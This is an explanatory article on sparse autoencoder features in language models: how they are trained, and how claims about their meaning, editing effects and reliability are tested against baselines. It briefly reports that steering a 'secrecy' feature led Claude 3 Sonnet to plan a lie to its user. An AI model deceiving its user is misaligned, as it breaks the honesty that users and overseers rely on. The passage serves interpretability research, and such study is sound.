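# How to test and state claims about sparse autoencoder features: meaning, intervention effects and recoverability

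## What sparse autoencoder features are and what was first claimed for them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. Some features seem to respond to Arabic script, some to bugs in code, and one to the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning such a feature up or down can change what the model writes. SAEs are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour, and researchers have used them to look for signs of deception, bias and dangerous knowledge. The strength of the evidence a feature provides depends on the exact claim made about it, and audits from 2025 and 2026 often found weaker support for such claims than the first reports did.

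### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but most neurons don't stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to such mixtures polysemantic.

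The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A model that uses these can store more concepts than the space has dimensions. The concepts then interfere with one another, so when one is present, the others look slightly present too. This interference does little harm if each concept is rare, because two of them seldom occur together.

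Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress synthetic inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five input features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs kept only the two most important features. When features were rarely active, the networks began to store more of them, in directions that were not all perpendicular. This can work because the interference between features can be filtered out. If five directions are spaced evenly around a circle and one is switched on at strength 1, the two neighbouring directions get a value of 0.31 and the two far ones get −0.81. A small negative offset cancels the 0.31, and a ReLU, the operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the negative values. They cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

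Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, which makes them weaker evidence for it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for one context, three tokens remain equally likely in the other contexts, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

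### How an SAE splits an activation

Write h for the activation vector. The SAE's encoder computes z = f(h), a list of feature activations that is usually much longer than h and almost entirely zeros on any one token. In the plainest version f(h) = ReLU(Wh + c), so each feature has its own row of weights in W and its own offset in c. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as b + Dz. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one feature, which is what that feature adds to the rebuilt vector, and b is a constant. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error, e = h − (b + Dz). The equation

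h = b + Dz + e

is therefore exact by definition, however bad the SAE is.

A feature's encoder vector determines when it is active, its decoder vector determines what it contributes, and the two can point in quite different directions. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the 2023 work, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Bricken and colleagues printed a comment by Nanda with their paper.

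Training adjusts the SAE to make this quantity small, averaged over a great many activations:

‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

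An invented example with two dimensions and three features makes this concrete. A model reads restaurant reviews. The first number in its activation records how strongly a review complains about the food, and the second how strongly it complains about the service. Let b be zero, and let the three decoder directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A sour review produces h = (1.3, 1.6). With encoder weights of (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and offsets of −0.1, −0.1 and −0.06, the encoder computes:

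- feature 1: 1.04 − 0.96 − 0.10 = −0.02, which ReLU turns into 0
- feature 2: −1.04 + 0.96 − 0.10 = −0.18, which ReLU turns into 0
- feature 3: 0.78 + 1.28 − 0.06 = 2.00

So z = (0, 0, 2), the rebuilt vector is (1.2, 1.6), and e = (0.1, 0). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. The code z = (1.3, 1.6, 0), which uses one feature for food and one for service, rebuilds h perfectly but has a higher loss, 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29. If sour reviews usually complain about both things at once, training will favour one merged "complaint" feature, even though this model by construction represents the two complaints separately.

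SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, cover the common ones:

- ReLU SAEs use the penalty above. It also pulls the surviving activations below their proper size, an effect known as shrinkage: used alone in the example, feature 3 would rebuild h best at 2.06, but the loss is lowest at 2.01.
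- TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs spread one budget over a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs get more active features than others, and switch to a fixed threshold once training is over.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and zero any activation below it.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small sets of features inside larger ones and train each set to rebuild the activation by itself; the sparsity comes from one of the rules above.

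None of these training objectives contains a term for what a feature means or whether the model's later layers use it. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the recovery of a particular structure as a separate endpoint, and Templeton and colleagues call the loss "only a proxy" for what they care about. A low loss means that a few active units reconstruct the activations well, and any further claim about the features needs separate evidence.

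Most of that evidence comes from edits and probes. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, or to its mean, while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction. A careful edit changes only the feature and keeps the reconstruction error e. For example, setting feature 3 to zero turns (1.3, 1.6) into (0.1, 0), and raising its activation from 2 to 4 gives (2.5, 3.2). If a researcher passes on the edited reconstruction without e, they cannot separate the effect of the edit from the damage done by poor reconstruction. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from the model's activations or from the SAE features, and it does not change the model.

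### What the 2023 paper claimed

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model whose neurons are polysemantic. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors and focused on one SAE with 4,096 features. Their main claim was that these features are far less polysemantic than the neurons.

Their main example was a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This 81% is the feature's precision, which rose with activation strength, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Its sensitivity, the share of Arabic text on which it is active, was less consistent. In random examples the feature missed the common prefix "al-", and a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. The correlation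 between the feature's activation and an automatic Arabic-script score, which reflects both precision and sensitivity, was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

They also saw a problem that later work still faces. An SAE learns from activations alone, so its features might reflect patterns in the text rather than how the model works. To check, they ablated the Arabic feature, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They then held the feature at its highest observed value after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, and the model's continuation changed to match the feature's label. Finally, they trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a matching feature in its SAE, with a correlation of 0.91.

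The paper states that its authors cherry-picked this feature and a few like it for being easy to analyse. To assess typical features, one author rated the interpretability of 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons in a blinded test. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it. The median feature range scored 12, and he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated version, Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to guess which tokens it makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

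When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the layer's activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. This measure became a standard way to report on an SAE. The paper advised taking the result "with a significant grain of salt", since rare features may account for a long tail of the remainder and not every feature is clean.

As a control, they shuffled the model's weights, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Judging by eye, without scores, they found that many of the new features responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the others. Later audits took this control much further. The paper takes "an agnostic position" on whether models really consist of features or features are just a handy description after the fact.

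### What the 2024 paper claimed

Templeton and colleagues tested whether these results would hold in a large model by applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product of Anthropic. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to) halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may remain in the error term e. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they were not active on any token in a sample of 10 million.

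The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from that SAE. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, rated roughly 1,000 activating examples against the feature's description and judged the strong ones highly consistent with it. The feature was also active on images of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text, and it was the top feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. These results are good evidence of precision at high activation. Sensitivity could not be measured rigorously, and "Scaling Monosemanticity" presents the Wikipedia test only as a basic check.

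When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was held at ten times its maximum observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. "Scaling Monosemanticity" calls steering results of this kind "compelling evidence" that its interpretations match how the model uses the features. But it also reports that interesting results typically required activations outside the range the feature reached on the SAE's training text, and that at around a hundred times the maximum the output became repetitive. The demonstration therefore concerns a state that ordinary text does not seem to produce.

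Evidence about ordinary processing came from a different experiment, in which the model had to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The authors ablated each active feature one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which resemble the steps of the inference. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between activation strength and ablation effect was 0.12, so activation strength is a poor guide to which features matter for the answer. The authors called the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

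They also compared the features with another way of steering the model. For seven concepts, they built steering directions by subtracting the average activation on one or two negative examples from the average on one or two positive ones. Two of these directions worked as well as the SAE feature, and five did not work usefully. So few examples make this a weak test of the alternative, though, and they noted that such methods might equal or beat features with more data.

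The paper drew most attention for features that seemed relevant to safety, such as those for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Holding a secrecy feature at five times its maximum activation led the model to plan a lie to the user in its written-out reasoning. The paper warned against reading much into the existence of such features and said it had not shown any of them to be useful for safety. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason for this caution in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), noting that the concepts "kill" and "humans" can both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

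*Scaling Monosemanticity* did not claim to have found all of the model's features. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers could find features for only about 60% of them. The paper's methods appendix also acknowledges that a feature "could consistently respond to something, and then have no function".

### Five claims that need separate tests

That concession separates two statements which readers easily run together. There are five worth keeping apart:

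1. The feature responds to X.
2. Editing the feature changes Y.
3. The model uses the feature to compute Y.
4. The feature matches an underlying feature, a variable that the model itself represents.
5. Information about X can be read out of some representation, or an edit has removed it.

The restaurant reviews show how they differ. Suppose the model must answer "go" or "avoid", and a researcher has labelled feature 3 "complaint". Its value is 2 on the sour review and 0 on a glowing review whose activation is (0, 0).

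Suppose first that the later layers ignore both coordinates. The label is still accurate, but neither ablation nor steering does anything to the answer.

The later layers might instead base the answer on a star rating printed in the review, and respond to the service coordinate only when it exceeds 3. On ordinary reviews the coordinate stays well below that, and the sour review reaches only 1.6. Steering the feature to 4 raises the coordinate to 3.2, which flips the answer to a five-star review to "avoid". A researcher might wrongly conclude from this that the model uses the feature on ordinary reviews, when it never does. A researcher might also wrongly conclude that the feature plays no part if the model does use these coordinates but has a backup copy of the same information elsewhere, because ablating the feature would then change nothing.

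Next, suppose the later layers add the two coordinates and answer "avoid" when the total exceeds 1. Ablating feature 3 lowers the total from 2.9 to 0.1 and flips the answer, so on this review the model's decision depends on what the feature encodes. But the model stores food and service as two variables, and feature 3 matches neither. An SAE that had learned the two separate directions would match both, but a researcher could still describe its features incorrectly. For example, they might label the food feature "complaint" even though it doesn't activate on reviews that complain only about the service.

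Ablating the feature sets it to zero and changes the answer, but the information that distinguishes the two reviews remains in e. The sour review is now at (0.1, 0) and the glowing one at (0, 0), so a probe that can tell 0.1 from 0 can still separate them. Information can also be lost without an edit. A probe on h can recover how the complaints divide between food and service, but when only feature 3 is active, the reconstruction always divides them three to four, whatever the review said. Any claim that information is present or gone therefore has to specify whether it refers to the original activation, the feature activations, the reconstruction, or what remains after an edit.

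## Describing what a feature responds to and testing the description

Most work with an SAE starts by describing its features in words. Any mistake in a description carries over to later claims about a "deception feature" or a "reasoning feature", so researchers need to test the description before relying on it.

### The usual procedure

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models do most of the work. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, trace the standard method to a 2023 proposal by Bills and colleagues for describing single neurons. It has three steps:

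1. Run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model, or a person, what those passages have in common. The answer is the description.
3. Give a second language model the description and some unseen text, and have it predict where the feature will be active. The closer the predictions come to the real activations, the higher the score.

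Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe a version for image models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They find the ten images that activate a feature most and caption every patch in them. One language model is given the captions and activations for five of these images and writes the description. Another is given the description and the patch captions for the other five images and five random ones, and predicts each patch's activation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

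Each step has limitations. A description written from a feature's strongest activations may be wrong about the weak ones. The Arabic-script feature, for example, was far less precise when it activated weakly. Here the test passages also come from the strongest activations, so the score doesn't measure how well the description fits the weak ones. The random passages are meant to show what the feature ignores, but few of them contain the concept, so they seldom reveal cases where the feature should have activated and didn't. Only one description was scored, and another might have done equally well. Lamsiyah and colleagues also report that models with randomised weights gave similar average scores in several settings, which raises doubts about how much a good score shows.

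### How a good score hides missed cases

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 tokens carry a concept. The feature is active on 500 tokens, and 450 of those carry it.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Feature inactive | 550 | 98,950 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 450/500 = 0.90 and sensitivity is 450/1,000 = 0.45, so the feature misses more than half of what its label promises.

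Suppose a flawless judge uses the label to predict activation, answering "active" exactly where the concept is present. The judge is right on 99.4% of all tokens, but always answering "inactive" would be right on 99.5%. Testers therefore tend to use equal numbers of active and inactive tokens. The judge is then right on 90% of the active tokens and 99.45% of the inactive ones, for an accuracy of about 0.95. The 550 tokens where the concept is present but the feature is inactive make up 55% of the concept's occurrences but only 0.55% of the inactive tokens, so a test with 500 inactive tokens would contain about three of them.

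The score hardly changes even if the feature's sensitivity falls tenfold. If the feature is active on only 50 tokens, 45 of which carry the concept, its precision is still 0.90 and its sensitivity falls to 0.045, but balanced accuracy drops only from 0.947 to 0.945.

Sampling by concept instead of by activation fixes this. Of 500 tokens that carry the concept, the original feature would be active on about 225, and the gap would be obvious. But someone has to find those tokens without using the feature, which takes a lot of labelling when the concept is rare.

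### Measuring sensitivity without a description

Tian and colleagues avoid the labelling by having a language model write the test cases. For each feature, they collect 15 short excerpts that activate it, including the ten with the strongest activations. GPT-4.1-mini is given these excerpts, without a description of the feature, and writes ten similar texts. Sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

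The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most of the features scored well. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues write that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity", but 82 is 6% of that group. However, they had already filtered out about four fifths of the 10,000 features they sampled, dropping those with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped activating when the excerpt was shortened. The 6% is therefore weak evidence about rare features or those that depend on a long context.

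The language model may have caused these failures by writing bad test cases. To check, the researchers mixed 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with real activating excerpts and with texts written for unrelated features. Annotators who did not know which was which rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples. So in most of these cases, the feature failed to activate on text that looks to a person like its usual input.

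This kind of sensitivity is narrower than the sensitivity of 0.45 in the worked example, because it is measured relative to the feature's own excerpts. For example, a feature labelled "harmful requests" might respond only to requests about weapons. Its excerpts will all be about weapons, so the language model will write more requests about weapons, and the feature may score close to 1 even though it doesn't respond to requests about poison, which the label also covers.

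Features in wider SAEs were less sensitive on average. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also declined with width in smaller SAEs of seven designs.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input. They measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as width and k grew together, while common ones went from 0.998 to 0.956. To separate the two causes, the researchers trained every combination of three widths and three values of k:

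- Raising k from 32 to 64 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.591 to 0.497, averaged over the widths.
- Raising the width from 3,072 to 6,144 to 12,288 gave 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570, averaged over the values of k.

Increasing k therefore made features less sensitive, even though it improved reconstruction. Huang and colleagues attribute this to crowding at the cutoff, where a feature that barely makes the top k can lose its place to a close competitor when the wording changes slightly. Active features nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Adding a training term that keeps features ranked above their close competitors raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on held-out texts.

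The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of k, the number of active features per token. Tian and colleagues found slightly higher average sensitivity in SAEs with higher k. But Huang and colleagues call a feature "rare" if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, and they leave rarer features out of their averages. In a million-feature SAE with about a hundred active features per token, the average feature is active on roughly 0.01% of tokens, so these "rare" features would be among the most common. Huang and colleagues also trained their SAEs on at most 10 million tokens, compared with 8 billion activation vectors in the 2023 Anthropic study. The cutoff mechanism is convincing for the SAEs they trained, but someone should repeat the experiment at normal scale.

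A paraphrase test also works only if the feature responds to meaning rather than to particular words. A feature that responds to the word "moreover" should not activate on a paraphrase without that word.

### Feature absorption

Training sometimes favors a feature that fails to activate on some of the cases it would be expected to cover. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. For example, a general mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates there and also represents mathematics.

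The sparsity penalty is enough to produce a "mathematics" feature that doesn't activate on algebra. Let (1, 0) be the direction for mathematics and (0, 1) the direction for whatever is special about algebra, so that a text on geometry gives (1, 0) and a text on algebra gives (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs the algebra text by activating both features at 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. If the algebra feature's decoder direction is tilted to (0.71, 0.71), that feature can reconstruct (1, 1) alone at activation 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The mathematics feature still reconstructs geometry as before. Training therefore favors the tilted version. In a TopK SAE, the advantage of the tilted version is that it uses one of the k places instead of two.

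The description "mathematics" would pass the usual test here, because every activation is on mathematics. But it would mislead someone who used the feature as a detector and assumed that no mathematics was present when the feature was inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the general point that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent. The sensible check is to gather the missed cases and see which other features are active on them. If one specific feature is active on nearly all of them, the label can exclude what that feature covers ("mathematics other than algebra"), and a detector can use both features. The second Arabic-script feature, which was active on text the first one missed, may be an example of this.

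### The case of the reasoning features

DeepSeek-R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and in it often uses words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026, first posted in 2025), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues guessed that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model, and looked for SAE features that are active around them.

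They worked with an 8-billion-parameter version of the model and trained an SAE with 65,536 features on its 19th layer. By comparing the model's traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, they picked ten words typical of the traces. Each feature then got a ReasonScore:

ReasonScore = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

"Near" means from two tokens before a word to three after it. A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total over all features. H runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature responds evenly to all ten words, so a feature that responds only to "wait" scores low.

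The researchers inspected the top 0.3% of features, 200 in all, by hand and kept 46, which they took to represent uncertainty, exploration and reflection. To qualify, a feature had to be active only where the concept was reliably present, appear across various reasoning tasks, and affect the probability of words that fit the interpretation.

Two further experiments supported this. Amplifying some of the features lengthened the reasoning and improved benchmark results. The best case was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where amplifying one feature raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems solved. That feature was one of nine the researchers had picked from the 46 for doing best on a different benchmark, where 29 others had made little difference and eight had lowered the score. The researchers also retrained an SAE in stages to trace when the features appear.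 None of the 46 had a close match in an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, and 4% had one after retraining on reasoning traces. The figure rose to 60% or 51%, depending on the order of the stages, after retraining with both the traces and the reasoning model.

Galichin and colleagues concluded that these features are causally linked to reasoning behaviour, but their evidence doesn't fully support describing the features as responding to reasoning. The score selects features that are active near ten words, so we would expect them to be active in passages full of those words. The examples for the manual check came from a corpus of reasoning problems, so they provide little evidence about whether a feature also responds to phrases like "wait for the bus". A feature for hesitant phrasing could also well be absent from the base model and appear in a model that often writes hesitantly.

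Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this kind of claim in six open models, including the model above with the same SAE. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer, dataset and selection rule, they took up to 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning traces and general web text. They then tried to falsify the label in two ways.

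The first test measured how much each feature's activation rose when cue words were inserted into ordinary text. The cues were two or three of the tokens and short phrases that activated the feature most. In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features responded. With the appendix included, the range is 43% to 96%. On the SAE from the earlier study, 77 of 100 features responded with one dataset and 59 of 100 with the other.

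These totals include some weak responses, because Ma and colleagues count any effect with a Cohen's d (the rise in average activation divided by the spread of the values) of 0.2 or more. They also tried several ways of inserting the words and kept the one with the largest effect. A large effect, 0.8 or more, is harder to dismiss. On the earlier study's SAE, 46 and 25 of the 100 features reached that level. In two older Gemma 2 models no more than 8% did, so how much the cue words explain depends a lot on the model.

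For features that passed, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, searched for counterexamples over as many as ten rounds. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature, and it reworded the reasoning passages that most activated the feature while keeping their meaning. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning text. A reworded passage counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The researchers tested 248 features from the main configurations and another 117 from three other models, and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

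The result of zero out of 248 is less conclusive than it looks. A determined search will find counterexamples to many descriptions that are accurate enough, and the main experiments included no feature already known to deserve its label, which would have shown how often a good description survives. A few successful rewrites show that a feature can miss reasoning, but not how often it does. The same language model also wrote the counterexamples and judged each feature. The test does establish that every feature examined can activate on text without reasoning and fail to activate on text with it. It also produced better descriptions. Many of the features respond to openers such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

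Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect this. Suppose that reasoning text adds two things to the activation: a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", in one direction, and a varied part spread at random over many directions. The sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. Take a cue of size 1, a varied part of the same average size spread over 100 directions, and λ = 0.4. The cue's coefficient falls to 0.8, so the cue keeps 64% of its squared length. The varied part's coefficients are typically around 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, so most become zero and the varied part keeps only about 1%. The SAE therefore keeps the cue and loses most of the reasoning that came with it, even though its dictionary contains every direction needed. Real reasoning may have more structure than this idealised model assumes, but the model shows how even a good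 SAE could end up with cue features.

Their small steering study adds little. Amplifying three features in one model left the AIME score unchanged or lower, and the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% in the worst case. They call the changes "minimal" in the abstract, which does not fit a drop of 24 points.

The published version of the earlier paper does not discuss these tests. The counts do not show whether its 46 features would pass them, because Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by a different rule. They also accept that a feature might respond to both cue words and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread over many features. It is fair to say that many of the candidates respond to phrases that are common in reasoning traces, but saying that they represent reasoning would need evidence that neither paper has.

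### Rival descriptions and hard negatives

The quarrel over "wait" comes down to two descriptions that agree on almost all available text. Four invented sentences separate them:

| | The writer reconsiders a step | The writer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "wait" | "Wait, that should be 12." | "Wait here for the number 12." |
| No "wait" | "That can't be right; it should be 12." | "The number 12 leaves from here." |

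A feature for the word "wait" is active wherever the word appears, while a feature for reconsidering is active wherever the writer reconsiders something, with or without the word. Reasoning traces mostly supply examples with both the word and reconsidering, and random text mostly supplies examples with neither. Both descriptions are correct for these examples, so distinguishing them requires examples with only one of the two. For instance, "Wait here for the number 12" is a hard negative for "reconsidering" because it contains the cue but not the concept.

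The test cases to write depend on the claim. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature for a grammatical contrast should still respond when the vocabulary changes, while a feature for a word need not. For example, if a feature doesn't respond to "That can't be right", this counts against the label "negation" but is consistent with the label "the word 'not'".

If a description fails on such a case, the natural next step is to revise it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi proposed revision by counterexample in 2025, and Lamsiyah and colleagues count it among the methods that turn a description into a testable hypothesis. The revised description needs to be tested on text that wasn't used to revise it. Otherwise someone can keep adding exceptions until the description fits every known case but predicts nothing new.

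A description can pass all of these tests and still fit other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed what the preprint describes as the largest public collection of expert labels for SAE features, and found that 82.1% of the features share a description with another feature. The usual score cannot detect this, because it compares a description with the activations of one feature at a time. If two features are both labelled "Arabic script", the label can score well on each. McCann proposes scoring labels on how well they distinguish features. The 82.1% figure describes short human labels, whose writers may never have tried to make them unique, and the features themselves may be quite distinct.

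*SAEExplainer* (2026) takes a quicker approach to the same problem. For 2,000 features of a Llama model, it compares how similar the features' decoder directions are with how similar their descriptions are. Features that point in very different directions should not have nearly the same description. By this measure, the paper's own method did better than the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. The Neuronpedia descriptions tended to be broader. The comparison can quickly flag vague labels, but two features with different directions can still respond to much the same text.

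### Describing a feature by its effect on the output

The descriptions so far cover what activates a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues credit Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) with distinguishing these from descriptions of what a feature contributes to the text the model generates. The two can differ, just as a feature's encoder and decoder directions can. For example, a feature might be active on the phrase "the capital of France is" and raise the probability of "Paris". "Questions about capitals" would accurately describe what activates it and "says Paris" would accurately describe its effect, but a reader couldn't infer either description from the other.

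One way to get an output description is to look at which tokens the feature makes more likely, as Bricken and colleagues did when they had Claude predict those tokens from a label. Another is to steer the feature and describe what changes. Galichin and colleagues generated answers while steering each of their 46 features at strengths from −4 to 4 times its maximum activation, and had GPT-4o describe each feature's effect. GPT-4o sorted most of the features into groups such as self-correction or checking numerical accuracy, and put five into a mixed group.

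That is useful, but it doesn't confirm the input description. If a feature responds to "wait", amplifying it may well make the model write "wait" more often, and the text will then look more reflective to a judge. An output description is a claim about an edit, so it needs the same controls as other claims about edits.

### What each test allows one to write

The wording of a feature description can be as strong as the tests support. It should include the corpus and the activation threshold, since precision and sensitivity change with both. The percentages below come from the worked example, except for the 70%, which is invented.

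| What the researcher did | What the result allows, if it is favourable |
|---|---|
| Read the top-activating passages | "The strongest activations we looked at are on X." |
| Predicted activation on unseen text, using top passages and random ones | "When the feature is strongly active, X is usually present." |
| Measured precision over the whole range of activation | "90% of the feature's activations on this corpus are on X." |
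| Found occurrences of X independently of the feature | "The feature is active on 45% of the occurrences of X in this corpus." |
| Paraphrased passages that activate the feature | "It stays active on 70% of paraphrases." |
| Added hard negatives and searched for counterexamples | "It responds to X, and in the cases we tried the cue Y was not enough." |
| Tested the description on similar features | "The description fits this feature better than the similar ones we compared." |
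| Steered the feature and described the output | "Amplifying the feature makes the model write more Z." |

None of these results justifies the claim that "the model is reasoning" or "the model intends to deceive". Chalmers notes that even a system that represents a whole proposition might believe it, want it to be true, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. A feature that responds to text about deception could be active in any of those cases, and also when the model is processing a crime novel.

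## Comparing scores with random baselines and measurement noise

An SAE with random weights can get a description score of 0.69 on a test where a trained one gets 0.79. Chanin (2026) found this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He took a public SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and made two damaged copies. In the first, he shuffled the decoder directions among the features, so each feature was active on the same text as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In the second, he randomized all the weights and set the activation threshold so that about 125 features were active per token, as in the original.

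| | Description | Probing, best five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the five features most closely related to a concept, such as a person's profession. The random SAE scores well above the 0.5 expected from guessing because, among 16,000 random directions, a few happen to line up slightly with the concept, and the test selects those for the probe. For causal editing, a tester swaps feature values on a word like "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan, then checks whether the model still outputs French as the language spoken there.

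A probing accuracy of 0.75 would therefore be unimpressive for this SAE. The shuffled copy also shows that the description and probing scores don't depend on the decoder, so even high scores can't support a claim about what a feature contributes to the activation or what steering it would do.

### Freezing half of an SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried baselines in which only part of the SAE is random. (Several of them also worked on the reasoning features discussed above.) They trained three kinds:

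- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions keep their random starting values while the encoder trains.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder trains too, but after every step the researchers push back any direction whose cosine similarity with its random start has fallen below 0.8.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

They did this for several SAE designs at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens and either 73,728 or 131,072 features. They report in their abstract that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", scoring 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

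No single baseline produced those numbers. These are the averages over three seeds for a BatchTopK SAE at the middle layer of Gemma, with about 160 active features per token:

| | Variance explained | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
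| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

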